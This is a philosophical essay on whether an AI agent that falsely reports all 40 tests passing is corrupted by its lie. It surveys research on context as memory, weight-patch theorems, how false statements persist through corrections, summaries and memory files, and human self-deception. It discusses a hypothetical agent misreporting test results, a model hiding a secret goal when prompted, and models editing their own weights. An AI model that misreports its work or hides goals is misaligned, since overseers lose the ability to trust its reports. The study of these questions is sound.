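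But a model works from its stored keys and values rather than the bare transcript, and in Asvin G. and Lindsey's experiment these apparently contained something like a plan. In this they differ from a ledger, which doesn't contain the plans of the clerk who reads it. However, an engineer can delete them and rebuild them from the transcript, whereas nobody could rebuild a person's working memory from a record of what he has heard and said.

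Even if a context is like working memory, that doesn't show that changing it can cause every kind of corruption. The contents of working memory change all day without making anyone a better or worse person. Someone with a wrong telephone number in mind holds a false belief, as Arendt's sentry did, but he hasn't acquired a vice. A context can also record everything the agent has done over a long conversation, which matters more for Aristotle's kind of damage. People keep such records in long-term memory, not working memory.

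### Otto's notebook

The ledger comparison assumes that a written record is outside the mind of the person who uses it. Andy Clark and David Chalmers challenged this assumption in *The Extended Mind* (1998). They imagine Otto, who has Alzheimer's disease and writes down whatever he needs to remember in a notebook that he always carries. When he hears of an exhibition at the Museum of Modern Art, he finds in his notebook that the museum is on 53rd Street and goes there. Inga, who has an ordinary memory, recalls the address and goes too. We say that Inga believed the museum was on 53rd Street even before she recalled it. Clark and Chalmers argue that we should say the same of Otto before he opened his notebook, because the entry plays the same part in his life as the memory does in hers.

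Clark and Chalmers point to four features of Otto's notebook to distinguish his beliefs from information he could merely look up. He rarely acts without consulting the notebook, can easily get at the information in it, and automatically accepts what he finds there. He also consciously accepted the information in the past, which is why it is in the notebook.

A model depends on its context even more than Otto depends on his notebook, since it can't write a token without one. It can also access the context easily, although models do worse as the context gets longer. How automatically a model accepts what is in its context varies, as Kumaran and colleagues found with Gemma. The agent may check its false report against a short log that is still in the context, but it will probably rely on the report if the log is gone. The same sentence can therefore go from one piece of evidence among others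 to something like a belief.

The false report lacks the last of the four features, because the agent didn't take the number to be true when it wrote the report. A false address that Otto wrote in his notebook to mislead a visitor would lack it too. Clark and Chalmers weren't sure that a belief needs this feature, since someone could perhaps acquire a belief through memory tampering. If a belief doesn't need it, a lie can become the liar's own belief as soon as he relies on it without checking.

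Critics of the extended mind, such as Frederick Adams and Kenneth Aizawa, reply that a thing can constantly affect a mind without being part of it. This objection is strong against the notebook, because Otto has a working mind even without it. It is weaker against the context, because the weights do no thinking on their own for the context to assist. But it still has some force, because the weights don't need this particular context and would run equally well on a conversation in which the agent had told the truth.

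### A weight change that the computer never makes

Dherin and colleagues proved a theorem that seems to support the working-memory view. It concerns the transformer block, which models of this kind repeat dozens of times. In each block, a feed-forward network processes the output of attention for each token separately. It first multiplies this output, a list of numbers, by a matrix of weights, W.

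Imagine running the block twice on the same token, once with the false report in the context and once without it. Let a be the output of attention without the report, and a + δ the output with it. Dherin and colleagues call δ the context vector, and it measures what the report contributes at this token. They then ask whether one could leave the report out and alter W instead, so that the network receives exactly what it would have received with the report in place. The alteration ΔW has to satisfy

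(W + ΔW)a = W(a + δ)

which means that ΔW·a = Wδ. As long as a is not zero, many matrices do this, and exactly one of them is the smallest, measured by the sum of its squared entries:

ΔW = (Wδ)aᵀ / ‖a‖²

Here aᵀ is a written as a row, and ‖a‖² is the sum of its squared entries. Multiplying this matrix by a gives Wδ, as required, because aᵀa cancels ‖a‖². The matrix has rank 1, meaning it is the product of one column and one row. Dherin and colleagues call it the minimal token-patch.

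For a two-dimensional example, let W be the identity matrix, with rows (1, 0) and (0, 1), which returns its input unchanged. Let a = (1, 0) and δ = (0, 1), so Wδ = (0, 1) and ‖a‖² = 1. Multiplying the column (0, 1) by the row (1, 0) gives a patch with rows (0, 0) and (1, 0). Adding this patch to W gives a matrix with rows (1, 0) and (1, 1).

- Applied to (1, 0), the patched matrix gives (1, 1). This is a + δ, the result that the block would have produced with the report in its context.
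- Applied to (0, 1), it gives (0, 1), just as the identity matrix does. The patch has no effect on inputs at right angles to a.

In most models, a copy of the attention output also bypasses the feed-forward network and is added to its output at the end of the block. Changing W can't affect that copy, so the rank-1 patch is enough only for a simplified block without it. For the full block, Dherin and colleagues also add δ to a bias, a separate list of constants at the end of the block. In the example, the copy would be (1, 0) instead of (1, 1), and the bias adds the missing (0, 1). They tested this on a ten-layer model trained to fit straight-line relationships, a standard toy task, and the two ways of computing its outputs agreed to about six decimal places. *A Simple Generalisation of the Implicit Dynamics of In-Context Learning* (Innocenti and Achour, 2025) extends the result to every position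 in the text and to a more realistic block design, but still only for generating one token at a time.

Engineers can make changes of this form deliberately. Meng and colleagues (2022) altered factual information in a language model by adding rank-1 matrices to its weights. If an engineer edited the agent's weights so that it treated all 40 tests as having passed, we would certainly say that the engineer had changed the agent. At any one token, the false report has the same effect on a block as a small edit to that block's weights and bias, so it seems arbitrary to count the edit as a change in the model and the report as only input.

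### Limits of the theorem

One reason it isn't arbitrary is that no computer calculates the patch. The machine runs the ordinary model on the ordinary text, and Dherin and colleagues describe the patched model as a different computation that would have given the same result.

More than one patch can produce the same result. In the example, a patch with rows (0, 0) and (1, 1) would also turn (1, 0) into (1, 1), but it would turn (0, 1) into (0, 2). Dherin and colleagues choose the smallest patch because it disturbs the weights least, which is a sensible convention but doesn't show what the text did to the model.

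The patch also differs from token to token. Suppose that for another token, attention gives (0, 1) without the report, and the report contributes (1, 0). The patch for that token has rows (0, 1) and (0, 0). A single patch with rows (0, 1) and (1, 0) would work for both tokens, but it would also add (1, 1) to any token whose attention output is (1, 1), whether or not the report contributes that amount there. An engineer's edit applies the same matrix to every token, including those in later conversations. Reproducing the report's effect would require a new patch at each step, and removing the report would make each patch zero.

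Dherin and colleagues looked for a single patch that approximates the effect of a whole context. They calculated the exact patches for up to 100 sample inputs and found the one matrix that fitted them best. On a single-block model trained on the straight-line task, the outputs with this matrix moved closer to the true ones as they added samples, even for inputs outside the sample. This doesn't show how well one patch would reproduce the effect of a lie in a conversation with a large language model, but it suggests a useful way to measure that effect. A lie resembles a change of input if it affects only the answers about the tests, and in a different way for each question. If it instead shifts many unrelated answers in the same direction, a single fixed patch might capture most of the effect, which would then be closer to retraining the model.

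The theorem is also too general to identify corruption. It applies to any weights, including the random weights of a model before training, and to any text, so honest text produces patches too. Dherin and colleagues also show that one can write the successive patches as steps of gradient descent, the usual method of training, but they note that the same algebra works for any sequence of added changes. Their toy task gives better evidence of something like learning, because the patches there pointed in much the same direction as real training steps.

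So the theorem lets us write the function with the conversation filled in as an ordinary function with different weights. This undermines one version of the fixed-function view, on which a change of input and a change of weights must have different kinds of effect, because at a single token they can have exactly the same effect. The two changes differ in how many inputs they affect and how long they last, but only in degree.

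### Which thing told the lie?

Whether the liar changed depends on what counts as the liar. To lie about the tests, the liar has to represent three of them as having failed, and that information came from the context. The weights contain nothing about this log, though they are the obvious candidate for the liar because they are what people download, name and compare. Someone who treats the context as mere input to the model therefore has trouble saying that the model lied at all. But if the context is part of the liar, then the liar changed when the false report was added to the context.

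A defender of the fixed-function view might answer that the belief is in the activations that arise while the model reads the log, rather than in the weights or the text, just as a clerk who has read his ledger has a belief that is not on the page. But the results of the model's reading stay in the stored keys and values, so the belief still belongs to the running system, and the false report adds entries to the same store. The weights more plausibly hold the belief when a model lies about something it learned in training, such as whether sound can travel through a vacuum. Even then, the same weights produce true and false answers in thousands of conversations at once, so it is odd to say that they told this lie to this user.

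In *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, Chalmers argues that a user talks to a virtual entity tied to the memory of one conversation, rather than to the abstract model or the hardware. He credits this entity only with quasi-beliefs and quasi-desires, leaving open whether it has real ones. *Are LLMs persisting interlocutors?* explains his comparison with the shopping cart on Amazon's website, which remains one cart and keeps its contents even when machines around the world handle it in turn. In the agent's case, the conversation would correspond to the cart, and the false report to an item in it.

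Jonathan Birch denies that anything of this sort persists. As Keeling and Street (2026) present his argument in *Chuck, Wilson and the emergence of artificial minds in human-AI conversations*, different data centres may process successive steps of a conversation, and only a textual record continues from one step to the next. He compares this to a doctor who takes over another doctor's patient and relies on the clinical notes. If Birch is right, whatever writes the release note is a successor misled by false notes, and the liar no longer exists to be corrupted. Keeling and Street reply that a successor with exactly the same memories and dispositions would presumably continue the first doctor's mental life, and that two running copies of one model are duplicates in this way. They accept that the reply is weaker when a service passes the conversation between different models.

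An even shorter-lived candidate is a single processing event. *One reason why we might be especially uncertain about AI* describes a view on which every such event in a conversation is a separate subject with its own welfare. If the liar were such an event, and an event is one round of computation, it couldn't finish the sentence "All 40 tests pass", because one round produces one token. It could hardly count as a liar, let alone one corrupted by lying.

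### The character as the liar

The last main candidate is the character that the model plays. Marks and colleagues compare the language model to an author and the Assistant to someone in the author's story. They think it is risky to attribute beliefs and goals to the model itself but sensible to attribute them to the character, as readers do with people in novels. If they are right, the Assistant is the one lying when the model writes a lie in the Assistant's voice.

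One of their examples shows how a liar can exist even though nothing in the weights resembles its motives. They began Claude Opus 4's turn with the start of a thought in which it reminds itself not to reveal its secret goal. The model completed the thought with a goal of making paperclips and a plan to hide it, then gave the user a harmless answer. Marks and colleagues find it extremely implausible that Claude's training had encouraged this goal, a stock example in stories about dangerous AI, so the schemer apparently came from the words they had written.

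Often there is no single character to identify. Shanahan writes of systems that role-play a distribution of characters at the same time. He, Kyle McDonell and Laria Reynolds illustrate this in *Role Play with Large Language Models* (2023) with the game of twenty questions. A model says that it has thought of an object and answers questions about it. If one then generates its final answer several times, it may name a different object each time, all of them consistent with its earlier answers. In the same way, the agent's messages before the test run may fit both an honest assistant and a dishonest one. The false report rules out many of the honest characters, so the range of characters that the model might go on to play gets worse. On this view, it is misleading to say that an honest agent turned dishonest, because the conversation had not yet settled which kind of agent was speaking.

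Marks and colleagues are unsure whether the agency lies in the character. At one extreme, the model has alien goals and wears the Assistant as a mask. The liar would then be the model, whatever the Assistant seems to believe. At the other extreme, the model is like an operating system that runs a simulation, and only the Assistant has goals. In one experiment, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had to continue a message from a user who tosses a coin to decide whether to ask for help with an easy probability problem (heads) or with poisoning a city's water (tails). The model continued with "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1%, although the Assistant wasn't the one speaking. In experiments of this kind, the version of the model before assistant training typically treated the two results as about equally likely. So the Assistant's preferences can affect text outside its own turns, which makes it harder to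 separate the character from the model. Marks and colleagues don't think their observations give much evidence for any of these views.

They also raise the possibility that the model continues a conversation as a story in which a helpful assistant gradually becomes corrupt. The Assistant would then get worse after its first lie, but not because lying had corrupted it. Both the lie and the decline would come from the kind of story the model was writing.

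Keeling and Street argue instead that the character arises between the user and the model as each tries to anticipate the other, and that the context records the character's mental states. Following the philosopher Daniel Dennett, they count these states as real if we need them to predict the conversation efficiently. By that test, the agent's change after a lie could be real. For example, we would predict its answers better by supposing that it now believes all 40 tests passed than by supposing that it is still covering something up. But the programmer helps sustain the character, so the agent would not have corrupted itself entirely on its own.

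### When a worse character is a different character

If the liar is a character, a large enough change may replace it rather than corrupt it. *Where is the Mind?* (2026) proposes two ways to tie a mind to a persona. On the instance-persona view, a mind lasts only as long as one persona stays active in a conversation, and a new persona means a new mind. On the model-persona view, a mind is the set of mechanisms in the model that operate whenever a given persona is active, in any conversation.

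Suppose that lying about the tests shifts the agent from an honest persona to a dishonest one. On the instance-persona view, the honest mind has ended and a dishonest one has begun. On the model-persona view, one set of mechanisms has become inactive and another active, but neither has changed since training. On both views, nobody has become worse, although the programmer now has a worse assistant. By contrast, a man who turns from honesty to lying is still the same man, so we can say that he became corrupt. The persona views allow for corruption only when the agent changes within a persona, and the model-persona view seems to exclude even that as long as the weights stay fixed.

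The table applies these accounts to the false test report.

| Candidate | Did it lie? | Did the lie change it? | How long does it exist? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The weights | Doubtful, since they contain nothing about the log | No | As long as someone keeps a copy |
| The running conversation (weights plus context) | Yes, if it can take anything to be true | Yes, and for the worse if it now relies on the false count | As long as someone keeps the text and continues it |
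| The character in this conversation | Yes, if characters have beliefs | Perhaps, unless another character has replaced it | As long as the model goes on playing it |
| The mechanisms behind a persona | Yes, on the model-persona view | No | As long as the weights |
| One round of computation | No, since it produces a single token | No | A fraction of a second |

*The Artificial Self* argues that there are many coherent ways to draw the boundary of an AI's identity, including the instance, the model and the persona, so the question may have no single answer. But for a lie about something in the context, the choice is not arbitrary, because the running conversation has the best claim of the candidates in the table to have read the log, told the lie and written the release note. If the character stayed the same, it did all of this too, and is then hard to separate from the conversation. The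 fixed-function view is correct about the weights, but the weights did not tell the lie. A lie can therefore change the liar, which exists only in this conversation, even though no weight changes.

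## What is left when the false statement is corrected or the conversation ends?

A lie can corrupt the liar only if its effect lasts after the lie is told. How long the effect lasts depends on whether someone corrects or deletes the false sentence or starts a new conversation, and on whether copies of the sentence survive elsewhere, for example in a memory file.

### Correcting a false statement

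Suppose the programmer discovers the failures and tells the agent that three tests failed. This adds new keys and values to the store, but those of the false report stay as they were. Ding (2026), in *Language Models Keep Abandoned Analyses*, tested whether overridden statements of this kind still influence a model. In one example, the text puts a meeting on Thursday and then corrects this to Monday. Ding compared the probabilities of the two days after the words "To confirm, the meeting is on". In a control text, the first sentence put a dinner on Thursday instead, so "Thursday" appeared in both texts but the correction overrode it in only one. The pull of the old value is

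pull = ln[P(Thursday)/P(Monday)] after the correction − ln[P(Thursday)/P(Monday)] after the control

In eight of nine models, the pull was between 0.6 and 2.3 nats. Each nat multiplies the odds of the old value by e (about 2.7), so a pull in this range multiplies them by about 1.8 to 10. If a model favoured Monday over Thursday by 50 to 1 in the control, the probability of Thursday would rise from about 2% to between 3.5% and 17%, counting only these two days. The model would still usually give the right day. In the ninth model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the correction made the old value less likely than in the control.

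A small remaining influence from the false statement may be reasonable, since corrections are sometimes wrong. Ding's experiment used 200 short items built from ten templates, and Ding supplied every sentence, so it doesn't show how strongly a model's own lie would influence the model after a correction.

Ding also blocked attention between parts of the text to trace how the old value reaches the answer. In six models, the pull toward the old value survived when Ding blocked only the answer from attending to the overridden statement, but disappeared when Ding blocked all later text from attending to it. The old value had apparently passed into the later text, including the correction. In the other three models, which included the two largest, at least half of the pull came directly from the old statement. Ding concludes that adding a correction works less well than removing the corrected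 text.

Shnaidman (2026), in *Reset Is Not Recovery*, compared several remedies after a user had repeatedly pressed a wrong answer on a model. The measure was how much more probable the wrong answer remained than in a conversation without the pressure:

gap = P(wrong answer after the remedy) − P(wrong answer in a clean conversation)

When the user asked Mistral-7B to ignore the earlier pressure, the gap was still 0.659 on a set of difficult questions. Shnaidman tested seven models on two sets of questions and counted each of the 14 combinations as recovered only if the gap, the accuracy and three other measures all returned close to their clean values. Retractions by the user, stronger instructions and requests that the model check itself each led to recovery in only 2 or 3 combinations. Replacing the history with a neutral summary worked in 11, and replacing it with a restatement of the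 facts of the task worked in 12. Deleting the pressure worked in all 14, but that result was almost guaranteed because the remaining text was nearly the same as the clean conversation.

Adding evidence raised accuracy much more than a retraction did. When Shnaidman left the whole history in place but added trustworthy evidence for the right answer, average accuracy rose from 36.8% to 92.9%. The evidence came from the question sets, so it was unusually good. The equivalent for the agent would be pasting in the test log again, which would probably help more than telling it that its report was wrong.

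### Removing the false statement from the history

Dutta, Patil and Bajaj (2026), in *Knowledge After Collapse*, studied false answers that models had written themselves. They used only questions that a model answered correctly when the question was worded in two different ways. A user then pushed the model toward a particular false answer for up to four turns, first by contradicting the model and finally by citing a trusted reference. As soon as the model gave the false answer, Dutta and colleagues saved the conversation and continued copies of it with different parts of the history removed.

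Their clearest results come from Llama 3.2 3B, a small model that gave in on 300 of 313 questions. The table shows its answers in 46 selected cases when the researchers asked the original question again.

| History before the question | Correct | The user's false answer | Anything else |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full conversation | 16 | 17 | 13 |
| Only the question and the model's first, correct answer | 32 | 1 | 13 |
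| Only the question and a neutral acknowledgement | 42 | 0 | 4 |
| Nothing | 41 | 0 | 5 |

In an earlier run of the experiment, the model was correct in 7 cases with the full history, 23 with the pressure removed and 42 with no history. Dutta and colleagues then repeated the experiment with more closely matched settings, and the table shows those results.

Oddly, the model did worse with its own correct answer in view than with no answer at all. Lingering influence from the false answer can't explain this, because that answer was no longer in the context, and the model gave it only once. The wording of the last request may be the reason. The model was told to answer from its own knowledge, "disregarding any prior claims", and after Dutta and colleagues had removed the pressure, the only earlier claim was its own correct answer. If it followed the instruction literally, it might have avoided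 repeating that answer. Asking the same question twice can also suggest that the first answer was wrong. Neither explanation is certain, and the difference between 32 and 41 could be chance, since it didn't pass the study's correction for multiple comparisons. Two other small models answered correctly every time with the same partial history.

In the earlier run, Llama 3.2 3B was correct in 9 of the 46 cases when Dutta and colleagues replaced the user's last push with neutral text but left the model's false answer in place. It was correct in 20 when they deleted both, which suggests that the false answer did some of the harm. But in a separate experiment on 167 cases, they compared histories in which the model gave the false answer with histories in which it only quoted that answer as unverified, and the results were consistent with a difference of less than 10 percentage points. How the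 user had presented the claim seems to have mattered more. The models repeated the false answer in 70 cases when the user had asserted the claim and the model's false answer was kept, compared with 13 when the history presented everything as unverified quotation.

In some cases, Dutta and colleagues also measured how strongly the model preferred the correct answer to false ones, using log probabilities per token. For 41 cases with Llama 3.2 3B, the preference was 3.70 before the pressure and −4.16 when the model gave in. When they asked again in the same conversation, it was 1.07, so the model preferred the correct answer again, but much less strongly than before the pressure. In a fresh context it was 3.50, almost its original level. Qwen 3.5 4B showed the same pattern.

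In larger models, by contrast, there was no sign that the false answer in the history did any harm. Dutta and colleagues tested six models with 20 to 120 billion weights through commercial services. These models gave in much less often, in 87 cases. When asked again in the same conversation, they were correct in 79 of these cases, compared with 75 in a fresh context.

The old conversation had an advantage in this comparison, though, because the question there told the model to set aside the user's claims. When Dutta and colleagues instead asked a reworded question after five unrelated exchanges, and told the model only to answer from its own knowledge, it was correct in 57 cases. Part of the drop may come from the new wording, since rewording a question can cause mistakes even without pressure. So the larger models could usually recover when told what to ignore, but this doesn't show that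 the false answer had lost all its influence.

All of these false answers were concessions to a user, not spontaneous lies. The model may have known that some were false, because it had given the right answer twice and changed it only under pressure. But a user who insists and cites a reference also provides some evidence, and a model persuaded by it has made an honest mistake. We can't tell from the experiments whether the model knew its answer was false or had been persuaded.

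A successful correction is also harder to interpret after a model has given in. In another experiment, Dutta and colleagues took 115 cases in which one of three small models had given in, and had the user make a further claim. When the claim was true, the models answered correctly in 108 cases, even without evidence. When it was false, they mostly followed the user and answered correctly in only 24, even though they were given verified evidence against the claim. So if the agent answers "three" after the programmer's correction, it may only be agreeing with the programmer again.

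### What a fresh context can't restore

The questions in these studies are about facts that the model can recall from its weights once the false answer is gone. The test results, however, exist only in the conversation, so an agent starting in a fresh context no longer believes that all 40 tests passed, but it doesn't know how many did.

Dutta and colleagues ran into a similar problem when they tried fresh contexts as a remedy. Whenever a model changed its answer, their software asked the question again in two fresh contexts and kept the result only if both agreed. This removed the few false answers that had persisted, 2 out of 200. But in a separate 200 cases where the user had corrected a real mistake, the number of right answers fell from 163 to 0, because the fresh contexts left out the user's correction along with the rest of the conversation.

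### When a summary replaces the log

Agents on long jobs often continue with a shortened version of the old context instead of a fresh one, through a process called compaction. *Context Compaction Theory* (2026) explains that an agent whose history outgrows its context window can summarise it or keep only a selection, and from then on the model receives this shorter text in place of the original.

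Suppose the agent that misreported its tests continues working until the software compacts its context. The summary contains the line "All 40 tests pass. Next: write the release note", but the log is gone. The same summary could have come from a different history, in which all the tests had passed and the report was honest. *KVMem* (2026) makes the general point that two histories, H₁ and H₂, can have the same summary, so that C(H₁) = C(H₂). For any later question q, it follows that

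f_W(C(H₁), q) = f_W(C(H₂), q)

If nothing else remains in the context, the agent that lied will behave exactly like the one that told the truth.

This makes the falsehood harder to detect from the agent's behaviour. *Slipstream* (2026) notes that once a wrong summary has replaced the original, the agent's later steps will agree with the summary, so they can't be an independent check on it. If the release note and the next progress report both repeat the summary's claim of 40 passes, the three statements agree but have a single source.

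Min and Chen (2026), in *Prune the Summary, Not the History*, found evidence that such entries cause failures. They studied GPT-5.6 Luna on 90 tasks in simulated apps, using the summary format of OpenClaw, a widely used agent program. Summaries in this format list facts, decisions, unfinished work and requests from the user. They checked whether a tool's output or the previous summary supported each entry. Support was missing for 67.7% of entries about unfinished work, but for only 3.4% of exact identifiers, such as names and numbers copied from the record. These are upper estimates, because the classifier that judged the entries tended to miss support.

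They then examined 35 failed runs and found that in 29, the action that caused the failure followed a particular entry in the summary. In 22 of these, no earlier output supported the entry, and in 3 an earlier output contradicted it. For example, a user wanted to send a friend the film titles the friend had asked for. The summary reduced this to sending the list of films, and the agent sent every title it had found. Since Min and Chen traced only failures, their figures don't show how often an unsupported entry does no harm. The entries also appear to have been mistakes or guesses rather than lies.

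A false report is especially damaging when nothing else survives to contradict it. *MemDoctor* (2026) distorted records in the memory of an agent that discusses images. This raised the rate of wrong answers by 68 percentage points when no other evidence was available, but by only 10 points when other records or the images themselves still supported the right answer. The agent quoted the distorted record in 97% of the wrong answers. The agent that misreported its tests still has evidence against its false report if compaction keeps the log, but not if compaction deletes it.

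But compaction doesn't always destroy the evidence. *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (2026) notes that agents can often reread their own files to recover what a summary leaves out. If the test program saved its log to disk, the agent could open it and find the three failures. But if the summary already gives a clear result, the agent lacks the most obvious reason to look.

A summary can also remove a falsehood. Shnaidman's neutral summaries usually restored the model's original answers, because they left out the user's insistence. Min and Chen improved the agent's reliability by deleting unsupported entries from each summary. Their method could catch the false test count if the log were still available when the software first checked the summary. But if the count passed that check, the method might keep it in later summaries, because an entry also counts as supported if it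 appears in the previous summary.

### When other conversations read the record

A summary is normally used in the conversation it came from, but many products also save notes for later conversations. Suppose the agent's software stores "The test suite passes" in a memory file. A week later, a new instance of the same model, which never saw the log or told the lie, reads this file before it plans another release.

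Xiao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Become Memories*, studied how a false answer spreads from one exchange to later ones. They replaced a model's answer with either a correct version or a false one that differed only in the fact at issue. One program used the answer to update the model's memory, and another used it to write the user's next question, and the two programs could receive different versions. Let Y be 1 if the error appears in a later answer and 0 if not. The first letter after Y shows whether the memory program received the correct (c) or the erroneous (e) version, and the second shows the same for the question program. The two effects are then

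effect through memory = E[Y_ec] − E[Y_cc]

effect through questions = E[Y_ce] − E[Y_cc]

where E stands for the average over all the conversations. The route through questions resembles the one that Arendt described, through the liar's audience.

Both effects generally weakened as the conversation went on, but the effect through memory lasted longer. Restoring the correct memory removed 70.2% of the remaining error, correcting the questions removed 27.5%, and doing both removed 98.3%. Sometimes the error disappeared from the model's ordinary answers but came back when Xiao and colleagues asked about it directly. The main results come from two small models and 144 constructed conversations in which the researchers supplied the false answers.

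An error in memory can also produce further errors. *How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents* (2025) describes agents that use records of earlier jobs as examples. If a record contains a mistake, the agent may repeat it, and the software then stores the new job as an example for later ones. When the researchers added errors to the starting memory of AgentDriver, an agent that plans a car's route through traffic, its performance dropped quickly within 500 runs, even though they stored no new records. Storing new mistakes as well can only make the problem worse.

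Deleting an error may not stop it from returning. Wang, Panaganti and Zhou (2026), in *More Memory, Worse Agents*, studied agents that turn records of their past work into general rules. A bad rule leads to bad actions, which the software records. Even if someone deletes the rule, the agent may later read those records and derive the same rule again. Wang and colleagues call this error reproduction. They found that new rules resembled earlier ones in ways that fit this explanation, but they describe the evidence as associations, not proof of the mechanism.

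They also tested a design in which the agent keeps the records but discards its rules after each task. On a set of simulated science tasks, an agent using Llama-4-Scout succeeded 9.4% of the time without memory, 7.2% when it kept both records and rules, and 30.6% with temporary rules. But on many other tasks and with other models, permanent memory of either kind improved performance. So storing an agent's own output does not generally make the agent perform worse, even though some of that output is wrong.

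Rules matter here because they can pass on dishonest behavior as well as false facts. Suppose the agent's record shows a false report, followed by an approved release and a satisfied programmer. Software that extracts lessons from past jobs might derive the rule "Report that all tests pass, so that the release can go ahead". An agent that followed this rule would be more inclined to lie about other projects, as Aristotle's kind of corruption requires. Wang and colleagues studied mistaken strategies, not dishonest ones, so their experiments didn't test this possibility.

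### When the weights change

A lie can also persist after its conversation ends by entering the training data of a later model, since developers sometimes train models on earlier models' conversations with users or on other text that models have generated. Wang and colleagues cite research on model collapse, in which repeated training on a model's own output makes its text reflect less of the range of the original data. That research concerns the general quality of the output and doesn't show that training on lies makes a model lie more. But emergent misalignment, such as that of the Llama copy trained on bad medical advice, suggests that it could.

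One transcript among millions would probably have no noticeable effect, and developers can filter out bad examples. The risk is greater if the lie succeeded. A training method that rewards the agent whenever the release goes ahead would also reward the false report and make similar reports more likely. But the change would then be due to both the lie and the training method, since an honest error that got the same reward could also have changed the weights for the worse.

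Some models can now change weights more directly. Fan, He and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights*, gave four versions of Qwen3.5 access to their own weights, their graded answers to practice problems in mathematics and a way to test their edits. The researchers blocked the usual methods of training, so each model had to decide for itself which numbers to change. One of the tools replaced a weight matrix W with

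W − αuuᵀW

where u is a direction of length 1 in the model's activations and α is a number between 0 and 1. This weakens whatever the matrix contributes along that direction by the fraction α. If α is 1, it removes the contribution completely.

The version with 27 billion weights made an edit that raised its accuracy on 490 new problems by 6.6 percentage points, although in five of the first eight sessions of this kind it withdrew its edits and left its weights unchanged. The version with 9 billion weights submitted an edit despite its own test results, and its accuracy on 200 new problems fell from 47.5% to zero.

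This is lasting damage that a model did to itself. No lie caused it, but one could in a similar set-up. Suppose a model tests an edit to its own weights, sees that it makes the answers worse and reports that the edit passed. If the software installs the edit because of that report, the lie has damaged the weights, and the damage lasts until someone restores an earlier copy. However, Fan and colleagues had to build special software to let a model edit itself, and an ordinary chat model has no access to its own weights.

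### The bare model and the deployed system

A bare model consists only of fixed weights and software that feeds it the current conversation, so a lie changes nothing lasting once the conversation is over. But anyone who has saved the text can continue the conversation a year later, and the false report will affect the next answer just as it would have on the original day.

The claim is not true of all deployed systems. A false report can outlast the log that contradicted it and the conversation in which the agent wrote it, and it can remain after the original memory is deleted. How long it lasts depends mostly on what the software saves, which engineers decide.

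But a lie can have lasting effects without a lasting change in the liar. If the liar is the running conversation, there is a good case that an agent continuing from a summary is the same liar, because it is still doing the same job for the same programmer. A new instance that reads the memory file next week is more like a colleague who trusts a false note. The lie has misled it, but it has not corrupted itself. A user who expects the assistant to remember last week might instead count the weights and the shared memory as a single agent, in which case the agent that told the lie is still affected by it.

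The evidence that these systems preserve errors also mostly concerns false information, not a tendency to lie. A false note that all 40 tests pass misleads the next agent about the tests. A note that a false report got the release approved might make that agent dishonest, but the experiments on stored errors have not tested this.

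## How does this compare with the ways people deceive themselves through memory?

An agent that has lost its test log and repeats its own false report in good faith has, in a sense, deceived itself. People can do something similar, but philosophers have found it hard to explain how, because a deceiver normally has to know something that the victim doesn't.

### Knowing and not knowing

A con man selling a fake watch knows it is fake but wants the buyer to think it is real, and he succeeds only because the buyer doesn't know what he is doing. *Real self-deception* (Mele, 1997) describes two puzzles that arise if self-deception works the same way. The static puzzle is that a self-deceiver would have to believe both that something is false, as the con man does, and that it is true, as the buyer does. The dynamic puzzle is that he would have to carry out a plan that works only if he doesn't know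 about it. Someone who sets his clock ten minutes fast to stop being late runs into the dynamic puzzle, because he soon learns to subtract ten minutes.

A few philosophers have concluded that self-deception is impossible. Others divide the mind into parts, so that one part can deceive another. Baghramian and Nicholson, in *The Puzzle of Self-Deception*, report two objections to dividing the mind this way. If the parts are enough like people to deceive each other, they may be able to deceive themselves too, and we would have to divide them in turn. And if one part of a person fools another, this looks more like ordinary deception between two parties than self-deception.

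### Deception spread over time

Another solution separates the deceiver from the deceived by time instead of dividing the mind. Roy Sorensen (1985) and José Luis Bermúdez (2000) argued that self-deception can be a long process that begins when someone knows the truth and ends when he no longer does. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Self-Deception* (2006) gives the example of an official who has done something illegal. She destroys the records and forges diary entries and emails that suggest she wasn't involved, knowing that she will probably forget doing this within a few months. By the time of an investigation a year later, she has forgotten, and the forged evidence convinces her that she is innocent.

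The official never holds both beliefs at once, which avoids the static puzzle. She also needs to hide her plan from herself only when she later reads the evidence, not while she is carrying it out. As Baghramian and Nicholson explain, Sorensen thinks the paradox arises only if we mistake one part of this long event for the whole. Bermúdez adds that people can lose touch with a long-term intention while they are still acting on it.

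The official has to forget both that she committed the crime and that she forged the diary. If she remembers the crime, she will wonder why her diary doesn't mention it, and if she remembers the forgery, she will know that the diary is worthless as evidence. She also has to trust the diary, and nothing else, such as a letter from an accomplice, can be there to remind her.

People can deceive themselves by planting false evidence and counting on forgetting that they planted it. Brian McLaughlin (1988) called this a memory-exploiting stratagem. In his example, Mary wants to miss an unpleasant meeting three months away, so she writes a later date in her appointment book. She expects that by the day of the meeting she will have forgotten the real date and will trust the book.

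Mele gives an example with an outright lie. Ike, a forgetful prankster who is good at imitating handwriting, has deceived his friends by secretly adding false entries to their diaries. He decides to play the same trick on himself and writes in his own diary that he was particularly brilliant in class that day. Weeks later, he reads the entry and believes it. Mele argues that if Ike intentionally deceived his friends, he intentionally deceived himself too.

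Some plans work even if the person remembers them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes an atheist who sets out to believe in God because it seems the best bet. If she succeeds, she may remember the plan and conclude that God used it to lead her to the truth. Her success depends on what Mark Johnston (1988) calls an autonomous means, a process that continues without her having to think about the plan. The fading of memory is one such process. Another is the tendency to believe what one practises, which doesn't require her to forget anything.

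### Is the diary case self-deception?

Ike seems to have deceived himself, even though when he reads his diary he is in the same position as a friend whose diary he has doctored. One could say instead that an earlier Ike deceived a later one, but the two are the same person, and a delay doesn't usually change who did what to whom. For example, a smoker who hides his cigarettes and can't remember the next day where he put them has hidden them from himself.

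A more serious objection is that the diary case lacks the tension that makes self-deception strange. Baghramian and Nicholson point out that spreading the stages out over time removes the tension between the belief and the evidence against it, and between the intention to deceive and the knowledge of the truth. By the time Ike believes his diary entry, he is being reasonable, because a diary is normally good evidence. Self-deception also often seems to happen immediately. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy mentions a philosopher who convinces herself that her article is excellent while she is reading accurate criticisms in a rejection letter.

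A defender of the diary case can reply that it is unusual but still real self-deception, since Ike intentionally caused himself to believe something he had known to be false. Mele accepts this. Some philosophers call it self-induced deception to distinguish it from ordinary self-deception.

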